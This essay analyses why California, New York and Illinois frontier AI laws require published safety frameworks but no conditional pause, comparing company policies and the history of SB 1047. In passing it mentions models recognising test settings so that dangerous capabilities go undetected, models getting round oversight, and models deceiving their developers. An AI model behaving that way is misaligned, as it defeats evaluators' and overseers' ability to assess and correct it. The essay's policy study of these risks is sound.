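# Why Frontier AI Laws Do Not Require Developers to Pause

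## Safety frameworks, conditional pauses and the laws that cover them

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed frontier AI laws, which regulate the companies that build the largest and most capable AI models. Each law requires the biggest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how the company tests its models for catastrophic dangers and what it does about any it finds. Several companies had frameworks well before any law required them. In some of these early frameworks, the company promised that if a model became dangerous before protections were ready, it would halt training or withhold the model until they were. None of the three laws requires a framework to include that promise.

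### What a safety framework does

A frontier model is ordinarily one at or near the limit of what anyone can build, but the three states define it more precisely, by computing power. Under their laws, it is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A chip doing a million billion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, so developers run many thousands of chips at once. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so they can take a model over the threshold even if the original run stayed under it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

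Regulators use computing power to identify which models to examine. A safety framework then addresses whether a given model is dangerous, in three steps. The developer names a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protection. It runs evaluations, which test how close a model is to the threshold. It also prepares safeguards to have in place by the time a model reaches the threshold.

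The reasoning behind this is the "if-then commitment". Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), the fullest early account of the idea, gives the core formula as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." It adds that, where necessary, the developer will delay release or further development so that the safeguards are ready in time. This second part matters more here, because without it the developer has not committed to any particular response when the safeguards are late.

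In the Carnegie piece's example, a model crosses the threshold for weapons of mass destruction if its interactive coaching could give a malicious person a substantial chance (above 10 percent, say) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise. Ideally, researchers would test for this by giving such people a laboratory and the model, then comparing their success rate with that of a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment safely. Researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks on harmless stand-ins, but mostly they ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. These tests are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may not have crossed it. Developers can leave a buffer for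 this uncertainty by acting when the tests suggest that the threshold is near.

Even a reassuring test result is less reliable than it sounds, because testers may fail to draw out a model's full ability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also found that models more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

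Safeguards come in two sorts. Some stop users from getting dangerous help. The developer trains the model to refuse, monitors requests, or tries to remove the dangerous knowledge, and then has a "red team" of testers try to get past these protections. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Anyone who steals the weights can train the refusals away, so a sufficiently capable model is a hazard even before release if it sits on a poorly guarded server. This is why if-then commitments cover training as well as release. The Carnegie example would forbid developers even to store such a model until their security is good enough. In practice, according to the piece, that probably means pausing development at the warning signs.

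Part of the commitment's appeal was that people who disagreed about the risk could all support it. Those who expected dangerous models soon could see it producing real protections, and those who thought the danger remote could expect it to require little more than some testing. The Carnegie Endowment piece acknowledges that the science was very young and that voluntary promises were unlikely to hold back companies racing towards a large commercial prize. A careful developer might also stop while a careless one carried on. The suggested remedy was an escape clause that would let a company drop its commitments if a rival not bound by them came close to building something more capable.

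### Four ways to stop a model

"Pause" can mean several different arrangements, which a single hypothetical case can help compare. A developer plans a 100-day training run. On day 50, it tests the partly trained model and finds that the model can already guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A competent thief could steal the model from the company's servers, and the company's red team can still get past the model's refusals in an afternoon.

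A developer can commit to a conditional pause, which means it will stop training or using a model if stated risks appear before stated safeguards are ready. If this happens on day 50 of a training run, the run stops while engineers improve server security and the model's refusals of harmful requests. Training resumes once both meet the standard the company set in advance. When Anthropic (2023) introduced its own version, it said the arrangement gives developers an incentive to solve the safety problem, because they must do so before they can resume scaling. It added that researchers can meanwhile use the most powerful models from the previous safety level to help solve it. Unless someone outside the company checks, the developer also judges whether the condition has been met.

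A deployment bar, by contrast, prohibits a developer from releasing a model whose risk is too high but allows training to continue. When training finishes on day 100, the model is presumably more dangerous than it was on day 50, and its weights are on the same servers, but the developer is barred only from releasing it. Whether the developer's own staff may use the model depends on the bar's wording. All three state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a bar using that definition would not restrict internal use. New York's law originally had a deployment bar, which prohibited release where it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

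Under a stop power, which lets an agency or a court order a halt, the test result on day 50 stops the run only if an official learns of it, decides that it is serious enough, and issues the order. Otherwise, the run continues lawfully to day 100. The advantage is that an official with a broad enough power could also act on a danger that no company had anticipated in its framework.

A moratorium bans a class of AI development regardless of a developer's safeguards. If the hypothetical run falls within that class, the developer could not lawfully have begun it. If the ban takes effect halfway through the run, the developer must stop and could not resume even with perfect security.

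Arguments about one of these are easily misapplied to another. For example, the complaint that a moratorium would halt harmless work is a weak objection to a conditional pause, which takes effect only after a test has gone badly. Accepting a deployment bar does not commit a developer to any limits on what it trains.

### From company policy to state law

The period in which frameworks went from a company's own idea to a legal requirement is short enough to list.

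- 19 September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, the earliest of the company frameworks. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.
- May 2024: Around the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies announce that they will write frameworks in a similar spirit.
- 2024: California's legislature passes SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of the later law, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts.
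- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.
- 19 December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act after agreeing with legislative leaders on amendments to follow, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic (2026) updates its policy page to link to version 3.0 of the scaling policy.
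- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the amendments, which bring the RAISE Act close to California's text and, as Cooley reports, remove its deployment bar.
- 6 July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signs SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The date is the one that Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, give; Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) has the following day.

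The voluntary practice kept spreading in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025.

All three laws require a framework only from a "large frontier developer", meaning a developer of frontier models that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with less revenue that trains an equally powerful model does not need a framework, but it must still publish basic information about each model it releases and report serious safety incidents. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that roughly five to eight companies count as large frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

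Geographic limits exclude few developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, but exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities. SB 53 has no express territorial limit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three statutes as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states anyway.

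The laws differ more in their starting dates than in their coverage. New York and Illinois also require large developers to register by filing a statement of their identity, owners and contacts and paying a share of the regulator's costs. Only Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party.

| Law | Framework duty begins | Registration begins | Independent audit begins |
|---|---|---|---|
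| SB 53 (California) | 1 January 2026 | No such duty | No such duty |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | No such duty |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

In early December 2026, then, California's is the only framework duty in force.

### The missing clause

All three states require a framework to cover nearly the same ten topics, which each developer must address in its own way. In California's enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these topics include the thresholds a developer uses, the mitigations it applies, and how, when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, it reviews whether those mitigations are adequate. These are all the parts of an if-then commitment except the required response, because no provision specifies what a developer must do if the review finds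 the mitigations inadequate. A framework that left senior managers to decide what to do at that point would seem, on the text alone, to comply.

A large developer must comply with its own framework, and the state attorney general can sue for a civil penalty if it does not. If the framework includes a conditional pause, the pause is therefore a legal duty, at least for as long as the clause remains. The developer can remove the clause if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The laws require developers to have a framework and follow it, but let them decide whether to include a pause.

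New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* flatly forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model only if the developer has not filed its registration statement or has not paid its fee. This ban does not depend on how dangerous the model is.

The American states made the industry's safety frameworks compulsory but left out their most demanding part, the commitment to pause. The omission is puzzling because that commitment was not obscure. The Seoul commitments of 2024 included a pledge, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the company's promise to pause as perhaps the most notable part of its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in effect when Newsom signed SB 53, opens by recalling a public commitment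 not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. California's legislators knew about the company frameworks, too. They wrote in the bill's findings that the major developers already had them as an industry best practice, and complained only that not every developer's reporting was consistent and sufficient. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models also includes a rule against proceeding.

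There are four possible explanations for why the laws do not require a pause. The first is constitutional. A state that orders a company to stop training or to withhold a model can expect a lawsuit over free speech, the burden on interstate commerce or conflict with federal law, and legislators may have kept to disclosure because they thought it would survive a challenge. The second is that no bill with a duty to pause could have got past the industry, the legislature and the governor. The third is that the duty was too hard to draft. A statute needs workable definitions of "dangerous enough" and "safe enough", and in 2024 the Carnegie Endowment piece said it was probably too early for policymakers to prescribe specific if-then commitments, though it imagined they might be able to in about two years. The fourth is that the duty would have been too hard to enforce. Even a well-worded duty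 achieves little if officials cannot see what happens inside a training run, cannot make the penalty for a breach exceed the cost of a delay, or cannot reach competitors who keep going.

These explanations can all be true at once, and a legislator may have held several without distinguishing between them, but they imply different histories. For example, if political resistance removed a duty to pause, an earlier draft should contain that duty. If no draft did, either the resistance affected what sponsors thought worth proposing, or the cause lies elsewhere.

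## What company policies promised and what the US statutes require

The companies' promises were narrower than a general commitment to stop when development became dangerous. Each company promised to stop only when a trigger it had defined itself was met, and most left themselves some way to continue. Even the strictest promise contained exceptions, so a law that copied it word for word would have contained them too.

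### The promises

Anthropic's policy was the most explicit about training. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy applied from 14 May 2025 until February 2026. It required both security protections for the weights and deployment protections for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If Anthropic could not meet the security standard, it would pause training of any model with equal or greater capabilities until it met the standard. Inadequate deployment protections would delay only the release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, made the decision and could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance.

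Under a note in version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that gave up the unilateral promise, describes the earlier commitment as holding "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description doesn't quite match the note, which made a firm promise partly conditional on what rivals did. Anthropic also revised the policy often, issuing four versions in its first twenty months.

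OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced a 2023 beta version, tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model is High in biology, for instance, if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have security controls while it develops the model and adequate safeguards before it deploys it. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, among other possibilities, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human help. If a model is Critical in any of the three areas, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

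Read literally, "specified" means the halt ends once OpenAI has worked out what adequate protection would consist of, which could be well before anyone has built it. Another passage mostly addresses this problem by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is still in development, but OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, recommends what to do and is supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive" as it can. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result.

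OpenAI's policy also has an exception for competition. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own safeguards. It must first judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

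Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, made a weaker commitment. If a model reached a warning threshold before protections were ready, the company would either pause further deployment or development or take additional steps, such as running more precise tests. It could therefore follow the policy without stopping anything. Google DeepMind has since revised the document. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, did promise to stop development, but only if a model would enable a catastrophe that attackers could not otherwise cause and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Meta would presumably not have to stop if attackers could already get the same help from a rival's model.

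The 2024 Seoul commitments were the broadest and vaguest of the companies' promises. Signatories promised to continue developing or deploying a model only if they judged that the remaining risk was below thresholds each company set for itself. They pledged not to develop or deploy a model at all only if no mitigation could keep the risk below those thresholds. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) reaffirmed the company's summit pledges, but no outside body could enforce any signatory's commitments.

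A legislator looking for an industry norm would have found capability thresholds, the "if" in an if-then commitment, in almost every frontier AI safety policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists them in nine policies, including those of Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Companies agreed much less about what should happen once a model crossed a threshold.

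### OpenAI's second framework

Under SB 53, it also matters which document a promise is in. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the company's framework under California's law. It has three risk tiers instead of two thresholds. The top tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons repeat the Preparedness Framework's definitions of Critical almost word for word, but the instruction to halt development does not appear beside them.

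The newer document does restrict deployment. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures have brought the risk down. For training, the document provides only that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use". This implies that someone would withhold approval if the risk were too high, but it does not commit OpenAI to stop. The risk processes also apply only to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, so they may not cover a partly trained model.

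When OpenAI (2026) announced the document, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI's strongest promise about training is therefore in the voluntary document, and the document that California can enforce contains weaker promises. An attorney general might argue that the two documents are one framework. OpenAI presents them as jointly describing its practices, the newer one refers readers to an appendix of the older one for details of governance, and the older one fits SB 53's definition of a framework (documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks). OpenAI could answer that the developer decides which document is its framework, because the developer writes and publishes it. That seems the better reading, though the statute does not settle the point. Anthropic likewise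 leaves the requirements of SB 53 to what it calls "separate compliance frameworks".

The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after concluding that its forthcoming Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that designation, the company's first at that level. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would be a real condition on training, and arguably a better one than the 2025 clause, because it would apply before a test had gone badly. At the time, however, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the proposal. In November, OpenAI's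 *Managing frontier AI risk* added a review as a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

### Ten topics and no required outcome

California's operative sentence has two halves that pull in different directions. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, which is about as strict as such language gets. The framework, however, is a document that "describes how" the developer "approaches" ten matters:

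1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework
2. setting thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
3. applying mitigations in light of those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations as part of the decision to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house
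5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations
6. revisiting and updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. setting up internal governance to make sure all this happens
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round its oversight

The fourth item comes closest to requiring a pause. It calls for a review when a developer decides whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, but not when it decides whether to continue training. Even if the reviewers find the safeguards inadequate, the developer has complied as long as it conducted the review as its framework describes.

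Items 7 and 10 cover the period before release. A developer that describes strong protection for its unreleased weights has to provide it, and one that describes close monitoring of in-house models has to monitor them. Neither item mentions ending a training run. Item 8 concerns critical safety incidents. The definition requires an injury or death, actual catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk, so an alarming test result does not qualify.

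The statutes' definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model when it could result in more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. (The Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.) Because the definition includes development, a developer's framework has to address risks that arise during training, but the developer decides whether to keep training.

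A court might read SB 53 to require some mitigation of catastrophic risks, but it is much less likely to require a pause, which the text never mentions. The act defines a framework as containing protocols to "mitigate" these risks, so a framework that promised to assess every risk and mitigate none would probably be defective. A lawyer arguing for a duty to pause could add that courts must construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes, and that the legislature found that collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care in development as well as deployment. But in the same finding, the legislature described its intent as creating "more transparency", which weakens the argument for a duty to pause.

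Transparency requirements put some pressure on release decisions. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. A developer could still release a model after an unfavourable assessment, but it would have to disclose that assessment, subject to redactions for trade secrets and security.

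### How a promise becomes binding, and how it stops

If a developer's framework commits it to pause under certain conditions, the duty to comply with the framework makes that commitment binding. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

How far the duty binds a developer depends on the wording the developer chooses. If the clause commits the company to stop training when its model exceeds a stated score on a named test, and to resume only after outside experts have failed to break into its servers, an attorney general can check each part. If the clause instead has senior leaders consider a pause in light of all relevant factors, the company complies by considering one, whatever its leaders decide. A structure like OpenAI's, in which leadership may reject a safety panel's recommendation, raises a similar problem even when the panel recommends a halt. Developers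 therefore have an incentive to be vague, because a precise promise creates liability that a loose one avoids, and they are not required to make either.

The 30-day rule lets the developer drop the clause if it publishes the new version and a justification. The developer doesn't need official approval or have to announce the change in advance, and no rule stops it from weakening the framework. The main check on the quality of the justification is the separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and that ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

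It is unclear when a change to a framework takes effect. On one reading, it takes effect when the company makes it, and the 30 days are only a deadline for publication. A developer could then drop its clause, resume training the next day and tell the public four weeks later. On another reading, the published framework binds the developer, because the duties to write, comply with and publish a framework all refer to the same document. The old clause would then hold until the new text appeared. The first reading fits the wording of the 30-day rule more naturally, but the second fits better with the purpose of requiring a public framework. Even on the second reading, a developer could publish the new version on the day it made the change. Presumably neither reading would excuse a breach that took place before the change.

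The ban on misleading statements also gives some legal force to promises outside the framework, because it applies to what a developer states about its "management of catastrophic risk" wherever the statement appears. A company could therefore violate SB 53 by advertising a pause promise in a voluntary policy while secretly planning to ignore it, but probably not by making the promise sincerely and later changing its mind.

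### New York and Illinois

The other two laws follow California's text so closely that the differences are easy to list.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the framework must do | Describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" them | Same as SB 53 |
| Rule on changes | Publish with a justification within 30 days | Same | Same |
| Official power to add disclosure duties | No | Yes | No |
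| Compulsory outside check on compliance | No | No | Annual audit |

New York's extra wording helps somewhat. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) calls for a description "in detail", and a one-line statement that management reviews safeguards before release would be hard to defend as one. But a developer can describe in detail a process that never requires it to stop.

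The New York law also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could plausibly use this power to make developers disclose whether they have a pause policy, or report when a model crosses one of their thresholds. A rule ordering developers to pause would be much harder to justify, because the specific examples the act gives for this power all concern information. The final version of the act also dropped the deployment ban, so the office would have no substantive safety limit to implement.

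Illinois's audit would test a pause clause, if a framework had one. The auditor examines compliance with the act's whole section on frameworks, which includes a duty to comply with the framework. The text from the Illinois General Assembly gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Those materials should include the test results that might have triggered the clause and the records of what happened to the training run afterwards. The auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any material deviation and the reasons for it. The developer publishes the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

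Levi and colleagues treat the audit as the significant step beyond the other two states, and it is for a developer that has made a precise promise, because it gives an outsider a regular opportunity to discover a breach the company had kept to itself. But the audit is annual, so a developer could finish a training run and start selling the model before the auditor arrives. The auditor cannot halt anything, and the report's recommendations cover how to comply better, not whether the framework should have been stricter. A developer with no pause clause could train past its own threshold and receive a clean report. The act also does not specify how to audit a year in which the developer had a clause until June and deleted it in July. The natural approach would be to test each version for the months it applied, and at least to check that the developer published its justification for the change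 on time.

### One training run under three sets of rules

In the earlier example, a developer is on day 50 of a 100-day training run. Its model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and the company's server security and the model's refusals are both weak.

Suppose first that it is 2025 and the company's policy has the same terms as Anthropic's version 2.2. The insecure servers stop the run unless the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer find interim measures that give equivalent assurance, which they probably cannot do with servers this bad. The weak refusals would matter later, at release. If the two executives ignore the policy and continue, they break a public promise. Employees may protest and journalists may write about it, but California has no framework statute to apply.

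If the same run took place in 2026, with the same clause in the company's SB 53 framework, the company would have a legal duty to stop on day 50. It would not have to tell the state about the test result, since nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived anyone. If managers quietly let the run continue until day 60, they would breach the framework, and an employee who works on catastrophic risks could report the breach to the attorney general with protection against retaliation. Managers could avoid the breach by stopping on day 50, deleting the clause on day 51 and restarting the same day. On the looser reading of the 30-day rule, the public would learn of the change by day 81, with 19 days of training left.

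If the training run will use 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in total, at an even rate, the model has had only 7.5 × 10²⁵ by day 50, which is below the threshold for a "frontier model". The company is already a frontier developer, because the definition includes anyone who has begun training and intends to use enough computing power. But a pause clause that applied only to "frontier models" as the statute defines them might not apply yet. A careful drafter would write the clause to cover training runs.

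In the third version, the company's SB 53 framework contains no pause clause. Senior managers review the safeguards before any deployment or extensive internal use, and the framework describes this review properly. The training run lawfully continues to day 100. If the company has described better server security than it has, it breaches that part of its framework, but it can cure the breach by improving the servers while training continues. Even if the managers find the safeguards inadequate at the review, they may proceed with deployment or extensive internal use, provided the framework leaves them free to do so and they publish the required summaries on release.

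The second and third companies have the same model and are subject to the same law, but the second has a duty to stop because it chose to write one down.

### What the wording reveals about the omission

New York and Illinois built on California's text, so the lack of a pause duty in all three laws does not show that three legislatures separately judged one to be a bad idea. The later two may have had their own reasons for not adding one, but a wish to match California would be enough to explain the omission.

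The statutes' wording also makes it unlikely that legislators left out a pause requirement by accident, because they followed the if-then commitment up to its last step, the pause itself. A law that requires developers to describe their policies fits the constitutional, political, drafting and enforcement explanations for the omission about equally well.

It is harder to explain why California did not add an eleventh topic requiring developers to describe the conditions, if any, under which they would stop training. This would not have required an official definition of danger. It would have been as easy to enforce as the other ten topics, and no more open to constitutional challenge than a duty to describe thresholds. Such concerns therefore do not seem to explain the omission. Political resistance might explain it, as might a belief that items 3 and 4 already gave developers a place to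 describe a pause if they had one. The enacted text is compatible with either explanation, and only the earlier drafts could show whether anyone tried to include more.

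## What the bill histories show about political causes

In August 2024, both chambers of California's legislature passed SB 1047, which required developers to describe in detail when they would shut down a model, including by stopping its training. An earlier draft would also have barred developers from starting training if the risk was too high. Stronger drafts did exist, as the political explanation requires. It is harder to tell who wanted each provision removed, and a few of the changes made the bill stricter while industry was lobbying to weaken it.

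### The bar on starting to train

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The 5 June 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to "refrain from initiating training" if an unreasonable risk remained that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed such a risk. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

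This was stricter than a conditional pause because it applied on day 0 of the 100-day training run, before the developer had spent anything, but weaker because it did not address day 50, when the alarming test result arrives. The developer had to forecast the danger of a model that did not exist yet.

The June draft also contained a small conditional pause on use. A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" from most of the bill by certifying in advance that its model would not have hazardous capabilities. A developer that was wrong but had acted in good faith stayed within the law if it reported the mistake and stopped operating the model until it had met the bill's safety duties.

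Both provisions disappeared within two weeks. On 18 June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed amendments that abolished the exemption and replaced the bar on training with a duty to take "other reasonable measures" against unreasonable risks. The committee discussed its main amendments one by one but did not explain why it was dropping the bar. It did explain why it was abolishing the exemption, quoting the California Chamber of Commerce, which had called the exemption a catch-22 because developers had to establish that a model was safe before training it but could not test it until they had trained it.

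The same objection applies to the bar on starting training, so it may also be why the committee removed that bar. If so, the deletion supports the drafting explanation about as much as the political one. A trade group had pointed out a real flaw, and the committee deleted the clause rather than fix it by moving the test to a point during the run, when there would be something to test.

The committee tightened other parts of the bill in the same set of amendments, so it was not simply giving industry what it wanted. Citing Merriam-Webster, it reasoned that "refrain" might only require a developer to try not to release a dangerous model, and it substituted a flat prohibition. It made outside audits compulsory from 2028. It also added training to the definition of a "full shutdown", which had previously covered only the operation of a model and its copies. Its one concession on shutdowns was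 that open-source developers would not have to be able to shut down copies outside their control.

### The bill that reached the governor

The final text from the California Legislature contained two stop provisions, and they treated training differently.

The ban on risky use and release expressly exempted training. A developer could not release a model, or use it for anything except training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. In the hypothetical case, the run could continue to day 100, but the company could not then sell the model or have its staff use it for ordinary work. The June amendments had prohibited only commercial or public use, so the ban expanded to cover more internal use over the summer, while companies were lobbying against the bill. A breach also became harder to prove, because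 the test changed from whether a model "can" cause or enable a critical harm in June to whether it "will" cause or "materially" enable one by August.

The full-shutdown duty covered training. Before a run began, the developer had to build the capability to stop the training, the model and any derivatives under the developer's control. It also had to write a safety protocol (the bill's term for a framework) that described in detail when it would use that capability, and implement it as written.

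The bill left those conditions to the developer, so it did not require a halt at any particular level of danger. But the protocol had to contain protections that would satisfy a duty of reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a developer whose shutdown conditions could never be met in practice might have struggled to show that its protections did so. As under SB 53, a developer could revise its protocol and publish the new version within 30 days. However, SB 1047 required the protocol to include shutdown conditions, so a developer could have rewritten them but not removed them entirely.

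SB 1047 therefore already contained a version of the missing eleventh topic, a requirement to describe when training would stop. It also had stronger enforcement than SB 53. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum for a first violation would be $20 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

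### Who objected, and to what

Anthropic's position is the most revealing because the company had made the most explicit promise to pause. In a July letter, Anthropic (2024) declined to support SB 1047 unless the legislature amended it heavily. It agreed that large developers should have to publish a safety protocol but argued that "the state should not prescribe or enforce what is in it". Under its proposal, the state would act before any harm occurred only if a developer failed to publish or implement a protocol, if a developer made false statements about one, or if a catastrophic risk was imminent. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of the developer's protocol would help determine whether the developer was liable.

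Anthropic's stated reason was that nobody knew enough to write the rules. Its own scaling policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a first product launch had uncovered many ambiguities. In its letter, Anthropic described such policies as "wet clay" and warned that early rules could lock the industry into bad practices. A company could sincerely believe this and also not want the state to enforce its promises, and a reader cannot tell from the letter which motive was behind Anthropic's position.

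SB 53 resembles the first part of that proposal, since it leaves the content of a framework to the developer. California did not adopt the liability rule that Anthropic called the core of its plan. Other people had similar ideas, so the resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic's letter shaped the law, but a leading developer had asked for something like SB 53's structure a year before the legislature passed it.

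In August 2024, the legislature gave Anthropic part of what it wanted. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), the amendments dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator, and narrowed the state's power to enforce the law before harm occurred. In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) still objected that the attorney general could seek injunctions before any harm had occurred, and called this a "vector for overreach". A state would need such an injunction to halt a dangerous training run.

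Other opponents rejected the bill more broadly. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that it would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in technology. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, which represent businesses, also opposed it, as did some of the governor's fellow Democrats in Washington. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter to the Assembly's speaker that acknowledged the August amendments but still found substantial problems with the bill's basic design.

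*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) lists the shutdown capability as one of three things that critics attacked, along with new liability for harms and a requirement that cloud companies identify their customers. The chamber of commerce's objection to shutdowns, at least as the Assembly committee quoted it, was about liability for open-source copies, not about a company having to interrupt its own training run.

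### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The Los Angeles Times headline mentioned the industry's opposition (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024), but Newsom (2024) gave other reasons. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting. He wanted regulation to be based on empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

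He did not mention the bar on risky use and release, or the shutdown duty. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. Read literally, his message contains no reason to leave a conditional pause out of a later bill.

His main stated objection is also hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later. That law uses the same computing threshold and puts its main duties only on the largest developers. If covering only large models was a serious defect in 2024, it was at least as serious in 2025. California also did not adopt the alternative of regulating by use. The blogger thezvi had attacked that approach in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, arguing that it would let companies develop dangerous systems unsafely and then rely on restrictions that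 nobody could enforce on users.

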